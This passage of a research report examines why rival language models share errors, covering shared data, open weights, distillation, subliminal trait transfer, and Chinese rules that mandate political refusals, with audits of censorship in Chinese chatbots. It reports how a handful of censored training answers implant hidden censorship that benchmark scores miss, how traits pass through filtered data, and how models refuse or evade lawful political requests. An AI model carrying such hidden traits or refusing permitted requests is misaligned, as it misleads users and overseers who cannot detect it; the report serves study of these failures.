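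*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four model families about the features of 300 writing systems. The families differed in which scripts they knew well, but they overreported and underreported the same features by similar amounts. The paper attributes these shared errors to the web text that all four learned from, arguing that the models differ in almost every other respect. That conclusion is too strong. Spiro considered three possible explanations for similar forecasting errors in three companies' models: overlapping data, similar training on human feedback, and the transformer, the basic design that the major language models use. The writing-systems study did not vary any of these, so it cannot separate their effects.

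Text in one language can have gaps of its own. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status in Chinese and in English. Several Western models gave answers closer to Beijing's position in Chinese. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, suspects the cause is Chinese web text, much of which comes from state media and censored platforms. This is plausible, but ten questions are very few, and for Gemini 3 Pro the difference was a single question. The Chinese models showed the opposite pattern. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and only one in English, which Chinese web text would not explain. If Ko is right about the Western models, a government that controls most of the writing in its language could give foreign models some of the same gaps as domestic ones.

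Purchased data could have a similar effect. Two developers might license the same archive, or pay the same contractor to write example answers, and so train their models on the same mistakes. Developers seldom disclose such purchases, so this remains only a plausible cause.

### Shared architecture and open weights

A common architecture might make models share faults by making the same patterns easy or hard to learn. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) offers some correlational evidence on this. It measures how models distribute attention across 850 documents and how closely pairs of models agree. Attention is how a transformer draws on some parts of a text more than others.

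| Relationship between the two models | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| One is a further-trained version of the other | 0.97 |
| Same family and data, different sizes | 0.89 |
| Same recipe, different random numbers | 0.82 |
| Same architecture, different laboratories | 0.79 |
| Different laboratories, data and ways of splitting text | 0.76 |

Agreement is only slightly higher between models that share an architecture than between models that don't, and the gap of 0.03 is smaller than the usual variation within either group. This fits the image experiments. Kim and colleagues found a larger effect for a common base architecture, but it may partly reflect shared weights, because many models with the same architecture were adapted from one released model.

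Shared weights are a much closer link. When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can download them and train the model further instead of training one from scratch. The table suggests that further training changes a model's attention less than repeating pre-training with new random numbers does, although the researchers measured the repeated runs on somewhat longer texts. A company that adapts another's weights may therefore sell a model closer to the original than one retrained from scratch with the original recipe would be.

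How much a model inherits from the foundation model it is built on also depends on the adaptation method. Bommasani and colleagues found that when a shared foundation model was adapted to new tasks, leaving it unchanged and training only a simple final layer consistently produced more shared failures than adjusting its weights. This evidence is causal and comes from experiments with older image and language models.

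The vendor's name can hide such a link. DeepSeek released six small models under its own name that it built on the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. An office that chose one of the Qwen-based models as a backup for Qwen would have two vendors, but both models would come from the same original weights. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) warn of the reverse, that products built on DeepSeek's freely available weights could carry over its political restrictions without their users knowing. They audited DeepSeek-R1 itself, not those products, so the warning is a plausible inference.

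### Distillation

A student model copies its teacher's wrong answers along with the right ones, so model families distilled from the same teacher can make the same mistakes even if they have no direct connection to each other.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory from September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024 and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

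According to the agencies, all six companies used some version of Claude and five also used GPT models. If so, a buyer who pairs DeepSeek with Qwen to avoid depending on one developer may have bought two models distilled from the same models. The advisory's details need some caution, because it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

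China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as standard practice in private talks with US officials in Chengdu in July, according to a November Reuters investigation available on AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

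Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, which show that distillation has spread from universities into industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a large Qwen model.

People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both accounts concern ability and don't measure shared error. A student model could gain much of its skill from its teacher and still get most of its mistakes from other sources.

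One of the agencies' recommendations could add to the shared mistakes. The agencies advise American companies that suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' answers to make them less useful as training data. If several Chinese developers trained on altered answers from the same American model, their models could all learn the same faults.

### Whether censorship passes to distilled models

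In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested whether one specific behaviour, censorship, passes from teacher to student. They collected 10,030 English prompts that three American models did not treat as harmful but that DeepSeek-R1 censors, either by refusing or by giving a stock answer in praise of China. They then gave the prompts to the six small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 using about 800,000 training examples.

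The distilled models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts. Ko cites this study as evidence that R1's censorship transfers to models distilled from it, but by these figures almost none of it did. Even DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored just 13% of the prompts. Naseh and colleagues chose the prompts because R1 censors them, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Still, two closely related models can evidently behave very differently on political questions.

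A second experiment showed that a student model can easily pick up censorship from its training examples. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten of these answers, the model gave censored answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30, about 3% of the training data, the figure was 95.5%. The censorship also spread to other political topics. The model's scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would not have noticed the censorship.

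This evidence is causal because the researchers controlled what they added. Together, the two results suggest that a student model mainly acquires the faults that appear in its teacher's examples. If a Chinese developer distils Claude's programming answers into its own model, that model may acquire Claude's programming mistakes without its views on politics. An auditor who knows only that one model taught another cannot tell which faults they share.

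### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even when they seem unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output containing anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student then named that animal much more often when asked for its favourite. If faults spread the same way, filtering a teacher's answers would not reliably keep them out of the student.

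In those experiments, the effect largely depended on teacher and student sharing a base model. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that training a student to imitate its teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's if both started from the same weights. If this condition is necessary, traits could pass this way between two products built on the same Qwen model, but not from Claude to Qwen.

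Later tests of different base models have had mixed results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction when Qwen and OLMo, an open research model, were each trained on numbers from the other. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher wrote a million number sequences. A Llama student trained on them named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training, while a Qwen student did so in 57% to 80%.

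Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, came closest to changing one factor at a time. They used Pythia, a set of small research models that includes versions trained on the same text in a different order or from different starting weights. One group of models that was supposed to have different starting weights turned out not to, so the researchers had to train two replacements. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers written by a teacher with no special preference.

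| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Typical rise in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the text | 47% | 6 points |
| Order of the text, but not starting weights | 16% | 2 points |
| Neither | 19% | 1 point |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

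Each of these shares is far above chance, so none of the shared ingredients is necessary. But transfer was much weaker between different models, and starting weights mattered more than the order of the text.

Sharing a base model seems to matter less with another form of distillation, in which the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models with this method, and students with the same base model as their teacher had no consistent advantage. A company can copy a model this way if it has downloaded the model's open weights, but not easily if it can see only a competitor's written answers.

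Studies also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a low-compute training method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt's wording. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt opened with the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them, close to the 9% for an untrained model. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect does not require LoRA. However, their strongest results between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

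All these studies measured harmless preferences, mostly for animals, rather than wrong answers. They give causal evidence that hidden transfer is possible, but no evidence that it explains the errors commercial model families share. The Pythia models could help researchers test this. Giving them a set of questions and counting the failures each pair has in common could show how much shared starting weights contribute to shared mistakes, at least in small models.

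### Common benchmarks and further training

Developers test their models on many of the same public benchmarks and tend to keep the versions that score best. A mistake in a benchmark's answer key therefore favours models that repeat it. Companies also reward similar qualities when they train on human feedback, and Spiro suggests that this may make models over- or underconfident in similar ways. These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has isolated their effect on errors across companies.

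In the hiring study by Bone and colleagues, post-training made different developers' models more alike, but the similarity may have originated earlier. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that post-training mostly reveals and strengthens habits that a model already has from pre-training. They taught a Llama base model to write metaphors, using examples that did not mention the topics they later tested. For most of those topics, the model then clearly favoured one metaphor, which it could not have copied from the examples.

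The next experiment added a single example for each topic. When the example used a comparison the model already favoured, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of its answers. When the example was implausible, such as comparing time to a sandwich, the model ignored it and kept calling time a river. The model needed five to seven repetitions of the sandwich example to learn it.

This is causal evidence about one model, and the test measured lack of variety, not error. It suggests that if rival base models already share a tendency, post-training could bring it out in each of them and make them more alike, even when their developers use different examples. But post-training can also introduce a new tendency if the examples repeat it often enough, as Naseh and colleagues' ten censored answers did.

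### Similar internal representations

Separately trained models may also process information in similar ways. A language model turns each piece of text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Jha and colleagues (2025) showed that one model's embeddings can be translated into another's, which would be impossible if the two models organised meanings in unrelated ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that findings like this may help explain why models make the same mistakes. For instance, if two models both give two legal terms embeddings that are too similar, both may confuse the terms.

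In the attention measurements, models from different laboratories, trained on different data, agreed at 0.76, compared with 0.82 for two runs of the same training recipe. By this measure too, separate development added little variety beyond what randomness in training produces.

However, similar representations do not necessarily mean shared faults. Two models that had learned geography perfectly would both place Paris close to France, and their embeddings would be similar because both were right. Models can also represent a question similarly but answer it differently, since post-training changes how they use the information. The number-sequence experiments suggest another limit, because traits that passed easily between copies of one model passed weakly or not at all between Qwen and other families.

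Similar representations might also be a result of the other causes rather than a separate cause, because models that learn from the same text are likely to organise it in similar ways. To show that the representations themselves produce shared mistakes, researchers would have to change only how one model represents a topic and check whether it stops making the mistakes it shares with the other model.

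## What Chinese rules require of every public model

The Chinese government publishes rules that influence Chinese model families, so researchers do not have to infer this shared influence from correlations. These rules, called political alignment requirements, lead to politically required refusals. They apply to Qwen, DeepSeek and any other model a company offers to the public in mainland China.

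### The 2023 Interim Measures

Seven Chinese central government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The agencies include the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police.

Article 4 requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. It bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as well as obscenity and false information. These terms are so broad that an accurate account of a famine might count as harming the nation's image, and the article provides no test. It also requires providers to make their models' answers more accurate,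 but has no rule for when an accurate answer is banned.

Providers must use training data and foundation models from lawful sources. If a provider discovers that its model has produced illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop the output, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. Article 20 allows the authorities to block foreign services that break the rules, so ordinary users in China cannot rely on a foreign model family as an alternative.

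Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the Measures as requiring government approval of every Chinese language model before release. Article 17 is narrower because it applies only to services with that capacity, although a general-purpose public chatbot would almost certainly be covered.

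The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. It does not name the police, but a system that only officers can use appears to fall outside the Measures because it is not a public service. A police force could therefore ask a developer for a model that will summarise banned leaflets. If the developer adapts its public model, however, the police version starts with the same gaps in its training and the same learned refusals.

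### From a technical document to a national standard

The Measures do not specify how a developer can show that a model complies. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, did so in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). The committee set numerical limits and told firms to submit an assessment report when they filed.

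Its successor is national standard GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), in force since 1 November 2025. A compliance guide from Tech Jack Solutions notes that the "T" marks it as a recommended standard. In practice it has more force than a recommendation, because its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, treats it as a condition of approval.

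The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values, including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also violence and pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation
- two failures of accuracy or usefulness in sensitive services, such as medical advice

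Many of these risks would worry developers in any country. Two Chinese models that both refuse to write a defamatory article may be behaving just as an American model would.

The first four groups, which contain 29 risks, also determine what a developer may use for training. Before collecting data from a source, the developer must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content carries any of these risks. It must repeat the check on the data it collects. A source can be a whole web domain, so if 6% of the sampled pages on a news site are unacceptable, the developer cannot use the rest of the site either. It must also filter all the remaining data. A companion standard covers training data in more detail. Under that standard, safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule, according to *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial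 Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The 2025 standard dropped several provisions of the 2024 document, including a ban on training on any information that Chinese rules block and a requirement that services built on another firm's foundation model use a filed one. The Chinese original, 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), does not require the use of a filed model. Companies still have a reason to choose one, because an app that calls a filed model directly needs only a simpler registration with a local office.

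The standard also requires providers to keep backups of their data, models and tools so that the service can continue. A second copy of the same model would seem to satisfy this, but it would help only in an outage.

### Word lists, question banks and pass marks

An appendix describes how to assess a service. The developer first builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the first group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums account for 2,500 keywords, and the developer decides how to distribute the other 7,500. The developer should update the library every week.

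The developer also needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and two banks of at least 500 questions each to test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer. The assessment then draws random samples:

| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
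| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, read by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, scanned by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark is in the main text of the standard, while the other marks in the table appear only in the appendix, which is for reference. The main text also defines a model's output as what it produces before any other processing, so a developer cannot reach 90% just by putting a filter in front of a model that answers freely.

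The bank of test questions that a model is expected to answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model that refused every question on these subjects would fail, so developers have to teach it to discuss them within official limits. A fluent answer that leaves out the important fact can be worse for an analyst than an obvious refusal, because a refusal would at least prompt the analyst to switch to a standby model.

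CEIAS thinks developers most likely write the harmless questions themselves. If so, a model can meet the 5% limit and still refuse many legitimate questions that resemble sensitive ones. Letting developers write their own questions also makes the other scores hard to compare. Two models that each refuse 95% of their own developer's banned questions may differ considerably on a set that neither developer wrote.

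### Filing, audits and campaigns

Under the 2024 document, a firm could assess itself or hire an outside assessor. If it assessed itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment had to sign the report. A firm that missed a requirement could explain why and describe how it planned to comply.

The Cyberspace Administration also does its own checks. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank quoted by Pan and Xu, specialised teams from the agency audited Chinese models, focusing strongly on politically sensitive questions. Inspectors can require a provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. Penalties under the Measures range from a warning to suspension of the service, and serious cases can lead to criminal charges.

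From April to July 2025, the agency ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. Pan and Xu report that Baichuan, by its own account, stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages. Two other companies, 360 and DeepInsight Technology, improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The firms thus changed different parts of their systems in response to the same campaign. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison of Chinese and foreign models does not prove that regulation caused the differences they found.

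How strictly firms follow the detailed standards is uncertain. CSET (2025) doubts that firms will heed every standard while rushing to release new models, and notes that the standards body often delays publication. But a firm can hardly ignore the filing itself if it wants to run a large public service legally.

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 filed services and 435 registered apps at the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 the totals had risen to 1,245 services and 955 apps, according to a notice from the Cyberspace Administration (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These totals count services, so they do not show how many separately trained models exist. The notice requires apps to display the name and number of the filed or registered service they use. A buyer can use this to check whether two apps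 run on the same model, but not whether two filed models came from the same weights.

The government extended its controls in 2026. An amended Cybersecurity Law with a clause on AI safety and development took effect on 1 January, as the law firm 植德律师事务所 had reported in advance in its bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2025). Rules for AI services that imitate human companions came into force in July. According to the firm's later bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026), the first phase of a new campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. China's planning agency said that it would speed up work on a general AI law. In their survey of the rules for businesses, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 judged that the regulatory system had largely taken shape.

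### What firms share and what each devises

The published rules give every developer the same targets but leave much of the method open.

| The same for every developer | Up to each developer |
|---|---|
| The 31 risks | Which statements count as examples of each |
| Minimum sizes for word lists and question banks | The words and questions |
| The 5% limit on unacceptable content in a data source | Which sources to consider, and how to judge the sample |
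| Pass marks for answers and refusals | How to train the model, and whether it refuses or gives an approved answer |
| A duty to check what users type | The filter, and how many violations lead to suspension |

Two models can differ in the ways listed in the right-hand column, but other links between firms probably limit how much. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek all helped draft the 2025 standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. These competitors worked on the specification together, whereas the programmers in the missile experiment were not allowed to discuss their work.

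Officials may also give many firms the same advice. Beijing's internet regulator offers one-on-one guidance to companies that file, and the city had 216 filed models by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Some firms may buy the same filters. The consultancy 数世咨询 (2025) found that demand for products that protect AI models began to surge in 2025, mainly because companies had to comply with the rules. Two services with the same supplier's filter could block the same harmless question even if both models would have answered it.

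If government auditors put the same questions to every firm, the audits would also make the models more alike, especially on those questions, because developers would train their models until they passed.

### Why one specification produces common failures

In the software experiments, some of the most persistent shared faults came from the specification that every team followed. The Chinese rules have a similar effect for a user who needs a banned answer. Even developers who never communicate will all produce models that withhold it, because each has met the same requirement.

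When engineers test software and find a mistake in the specification, they can correct it for every team. Under the Chinese standard, a refusal that the state requires is a correct result, so developers use tests to find models that would have answered and then retrain them. Developers who work more carefully will therefore produce models that refuse the same questions more often.

Eckhardt and Lee's theory shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two developers work entirely separately and their models barely meet the refusal requirements, so that each refuses 95% of banned questions and 5% of harmless ones. Suppose also that the two models refuse independently on any given question. The difficulty function then has two values, 0.95 and 0.05, and the size of the effect depends on how many banned questions an office asks.

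| Share of questions that are banned | One model refuses | Both refuse, if independent overall | Both refuse, in this example | Second refuses when the first has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 19% |
| 10% | 14% | 2.0% | 9.3% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 45% | 91% |

The second model would answer 95% of the harmless questions that the first wrongly refused, but only 5% of the banned questions. It would be a useful backup for a tax office but almost useless for a unit that studies dissident writing. A third model would add little. If three models each refuse 95% of the same banned questions, all three refuse at least 85% of them, however their refusals are correlated.

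Real models will not match these figures exactly, since the marks apply to each developer's own questions. Pan and Xu measured refusal rates from 10% to 60% among four Chinese models on one set of political questions, so the rules allow models to differ. The example also counts only refusals. If one model refuses and another recites the official position, their outputs differ, but neither gives the analyst the missing fact.

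Vague categories could lead developers to err in the same direction. A developer risks suspension if its model gives a banned answer, whereas if the model refuses too much, the developer risks failing a test that it may have written itself. Most developers therefore have a reason to make their models refuse when it is unclear whether a question is harmful. Their models may then refuse some of the same legitimate questions even though no rule requires it.

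An exemption for internal police systems would remove some of these shared failures more easily than others. A developer can switch off an external filter at once. Undoing refusal training takes more work, but the developer may still have a version of the model from before that training. Text that the developer excluded from pre-training is harder to restore, because the model never learned its contents. If several developers rejected the same websites under the 5% limit, their models could all lack the same facts, even in versions that refuse nothing.

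## Audits of Chinese models: whether they refuse the same things

Companies subject to the same law don't necessarily block the same things. Long before chatbots, Chinese internet companies drew up their own lists of forbidden words. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that the lists of two chat programs shared only about 3% of their entries. It also found little overlap between the lists of different live-streaming apps and games.

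Two keyword lists can share few words and still cover the same events. One might contain "June 4" and another "May 35th", a coded way of writing the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Low overlap between lists therefore doesn't show that a second Chinese model would answer most of the questions that the first refused. Testing that requires giving both models the same questions.

### Refusal rates on 145 political questions

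Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally asking each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had singled out for blocking. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 3% of the time.

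The Chinese models also gave some completely wrong answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with about 8% for BaiChuan, which refused far more often. Ranking models by refusals alone can therefore be misleading.

Pan and Xu considered whether ordinary differences in training data could explain the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if censored Chinese text had influenced them. But the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The two groups behaved much more alike on 30 less sensitive questions, which makes a general technical weakness an unlikely explanation.

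The results are consistent with the Chinese rules affecting refusals but do not prove that they do. The ChatGLM version that Pan and Xu tested came out before the 2023 rules took effect and refused least, but its academic origins might also explain that. BaiChuan, Ernie Bot and ChatGLM all date from 2023, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about the models that Chinese companies sell now.

### How different refusal rates can hide the same list

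Refusal rates of 60% and 10% don't show whether two models refuse different questions. The model that refuses 10% might refuse only questions that the other also refuses. The lists of refused questions would then be nested, with each shorter list contained in the longer ones. The table applies both possibilities to Pan and Xu's rates, treating each model as if it always refused or always answered a given question.

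| | Refusals independent | Lists nested |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that all four models refuse | 0.7% | 10% |
| Share of BaiChuan's refused questions that DeepSeek answers | 64% | 40% |
| Share of DeepSeek's refused questions that BaiChuan answers | 40% | 0% |

If the lists are nested, a stricter model refuses everything a more permissive one refuses, so it is useless as a backup for the permissive model, which can still answer some of what the stricter one refuses. Refusal rates alone, like average cheating rates, are not enough to determine which column is closer to the truth.

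### Censored text in Western models

Censored Chinese text may also influence Western models, as Ko suspected from their answers about Taiwan. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta with the same prompts in Simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, and in Traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Only the characters differed, so any difference in the answers probably came from the models' training text in each script.

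ChatGPT mentioned some tension with Han people when asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, but described mass detention and persecution when asked in Traditional characters. Every model in the study differed significantly between the scripts on at least one measure, and answers in Simplified characters tended to be more neutral.

The study's evidence on refusals is harder to interpret. Ahmed and colleagues counted a significant difference in refusal rates between Simplified and Traditional characters, in either direction, as possible evidence of censorship bias. Five of the seven models refused more often in Traditional characters, the less censored script. The difference could reflect safety training and have little to do with Chinese censorship.

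A later experiment, described in Fortune (2026), gives more direct evidence that training text can change political answers. After researchers trained a model on 64,000 examples of state-scripted text, it switched from calling China an autocracy to calling it democratic. A Western model that rarely refuses to answer may therefore still share some of a Chinese model's slant.

### What five chat services block

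A company can also filter its model's inputs and outputs. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied these filters on five Chinese chat websites in March 2025. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions and asked every service each one five times in English and in both Chinese scripts. The table shows how many questions each service blocked at least once.

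| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified (of 80) | Traditional (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao (from ByteDance) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao, although both have to follow the same rules. Yet Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao all blocked the same two questions every time, in both Chinese scripts, before their models began to answer. The questions were what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and what "May 35th" means. If the four services had blocked questions independently at their Simplified Chinese rates, the expected number of questions blocked by all four would have been only about 0.3.

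Beyond those two questions, the totals give little information about overlap. The next table shows how many Simplified Chinese questions both models in each pair could have refused.

| Pair of services | Fewest possible | Expected if independent | Most possible (nested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat and Kimi | 20 | 30 | 39 |
| Kimi and DeepSeek | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| DeepSeek and Qwen | 2 | 9 | 24 |
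| Qwen and Doubao | 2 | 1.5 | 5 |

Baidu-Chat and Kimi must share at least 20 blocked questions, because their totals add up to 100 and there are only 80 questions. For the other pairs, the totals are consistent with anything from almost no overlap to one model blocking every question the other blocks.

Some of the apparent differences between services are random and might change if the test were repeated. Ablove and colleagues found that filters on users' questions were very consistent, but filters on the models' answers were not, because a model words its answer differently each time. In 349 cases, a service blocked its answer to a question at least once in five attempts, but it blocked all five answers in only 29 of those cases.

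Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions on entry whether they were written in simplified or traditional Chinese, but largely different ones in English. For example, Qwen blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered them in Chinese. So an audit in English is a poor guide to what an office working in Chinese would experience.

The counts also leave out refusals by the models themselves. DeepSeek's model gave a stock refusal 36 times when no filter had intervened, and Doubao's did so 11 times. Doubao's low total therefore shows only that its filter rarely intervened.

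### Why one model has many refusal rates

DeepSeek appears in more of these audits than any other Chinese model, and its results vary enormously.

| Audit | What researchers asked | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 646 topics of censored news articles | No answer at all | 1.9% |
| Pan and Xu | 145 political questions in Chinese | Refusals | 36% |
| Ablove and colleagues | 80 sensitive questions in Simplified Chinese | Filter blocked the question at least once in five tries | 38% |

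All three audits used versions of DeepSeek available in early 2025, but they differ in their questions, how they accessed the model and what they counted as a refusal. The questions alone can change the refusal rate substantially. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) covered a broad range of social topics from July to September 2025 and found that DeepSeek refused 2.7% of prompts in Chinese and 2.5% in English. The refusals centred on sensitive Chinese subjects, but English prompts about free speech and Chinese prompts about the persecution of intellectuals were among those refused most often.

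The 1.9% refusal rate that Qiu and colleagues found for DeepSeek-R1 also excludes many evasive answers. They asked the model to comment on each topic and compared its answer with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. In 72 cases (11.1%), the reasoning mentioned the topic's keywords but the answer contained none of them. Counting these with the 12 outright refusals raises the failure rate to 13%. The evasive answers mostly concerned criticism of the government and calls for collective action.

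Other Chinese models also avoid subjects without refusing to discuss them. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen on about 30 topics. None of the three gave any information about Liu Xiaobo. DeepSeek refused most often, while Ernie and Qwen tended to give longer answers that followed the official line. If an auditor counted only refusals, Qwen would look like a good backup for DeepSeek on questions where neither provides the facts.

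The three models did differ in some ways, however. When Reporters Without Borders asked about China's place in its press freedom index, DeepSeek said it could not answer and Ernie attacked the organisation. Qwen defended the government's record but gave the previous year's ranking.

### Four newer models and 72 requests about China

The 2026 audits cover newer models, and one audit supports a firm conclusion about overlap. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the place names and the word for the government.

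In English, the four models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 28% of those set in invented places. Kimi, for instance, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in a Chinese one.

The four models each received 72 requests about China and refused in 248 of their 288 responses. The other 40 responses covered at most 40 requests, so all four models refused at least 32 of the requests (44%), and a user with access to all four would have had no help with those. All four would have refused about 55% of the requests if they had refused independently at the average rate, and 86% if they had refused exactly the same ones.

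Some of this agreement may not be due to Chinese rules. Four American models refused 23% of the same requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy. They still refused far less often than the Chinese models, so an American model would usually have been a better backup.

The models most often refused requests that involved mobilising others, rejecting 60% of them, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They often refused to help people organise even when the activity supported the government. This matches the pattern in Qiu and colleagues' audit of DeepSeek and suggests that these companies' models share a tendency to refuse requests about organised activity as well as about particular events.

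When asked in Chinese, the models refused outright less often but deflected more often, for example by sending the user to official channels. They deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. The minimum of 32 shared refusals therefore applies only to the English test. Liu and colleagues conclude that refusal rates are an incomplete measure of political control.

### Questions about other countries

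CEIAS tested for a different kind of failure, in which a model answers a question about another country by stating China's official position. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, first in English and later in Mandarin. An answer failed if material about China substantially displaced what the user had asked for.

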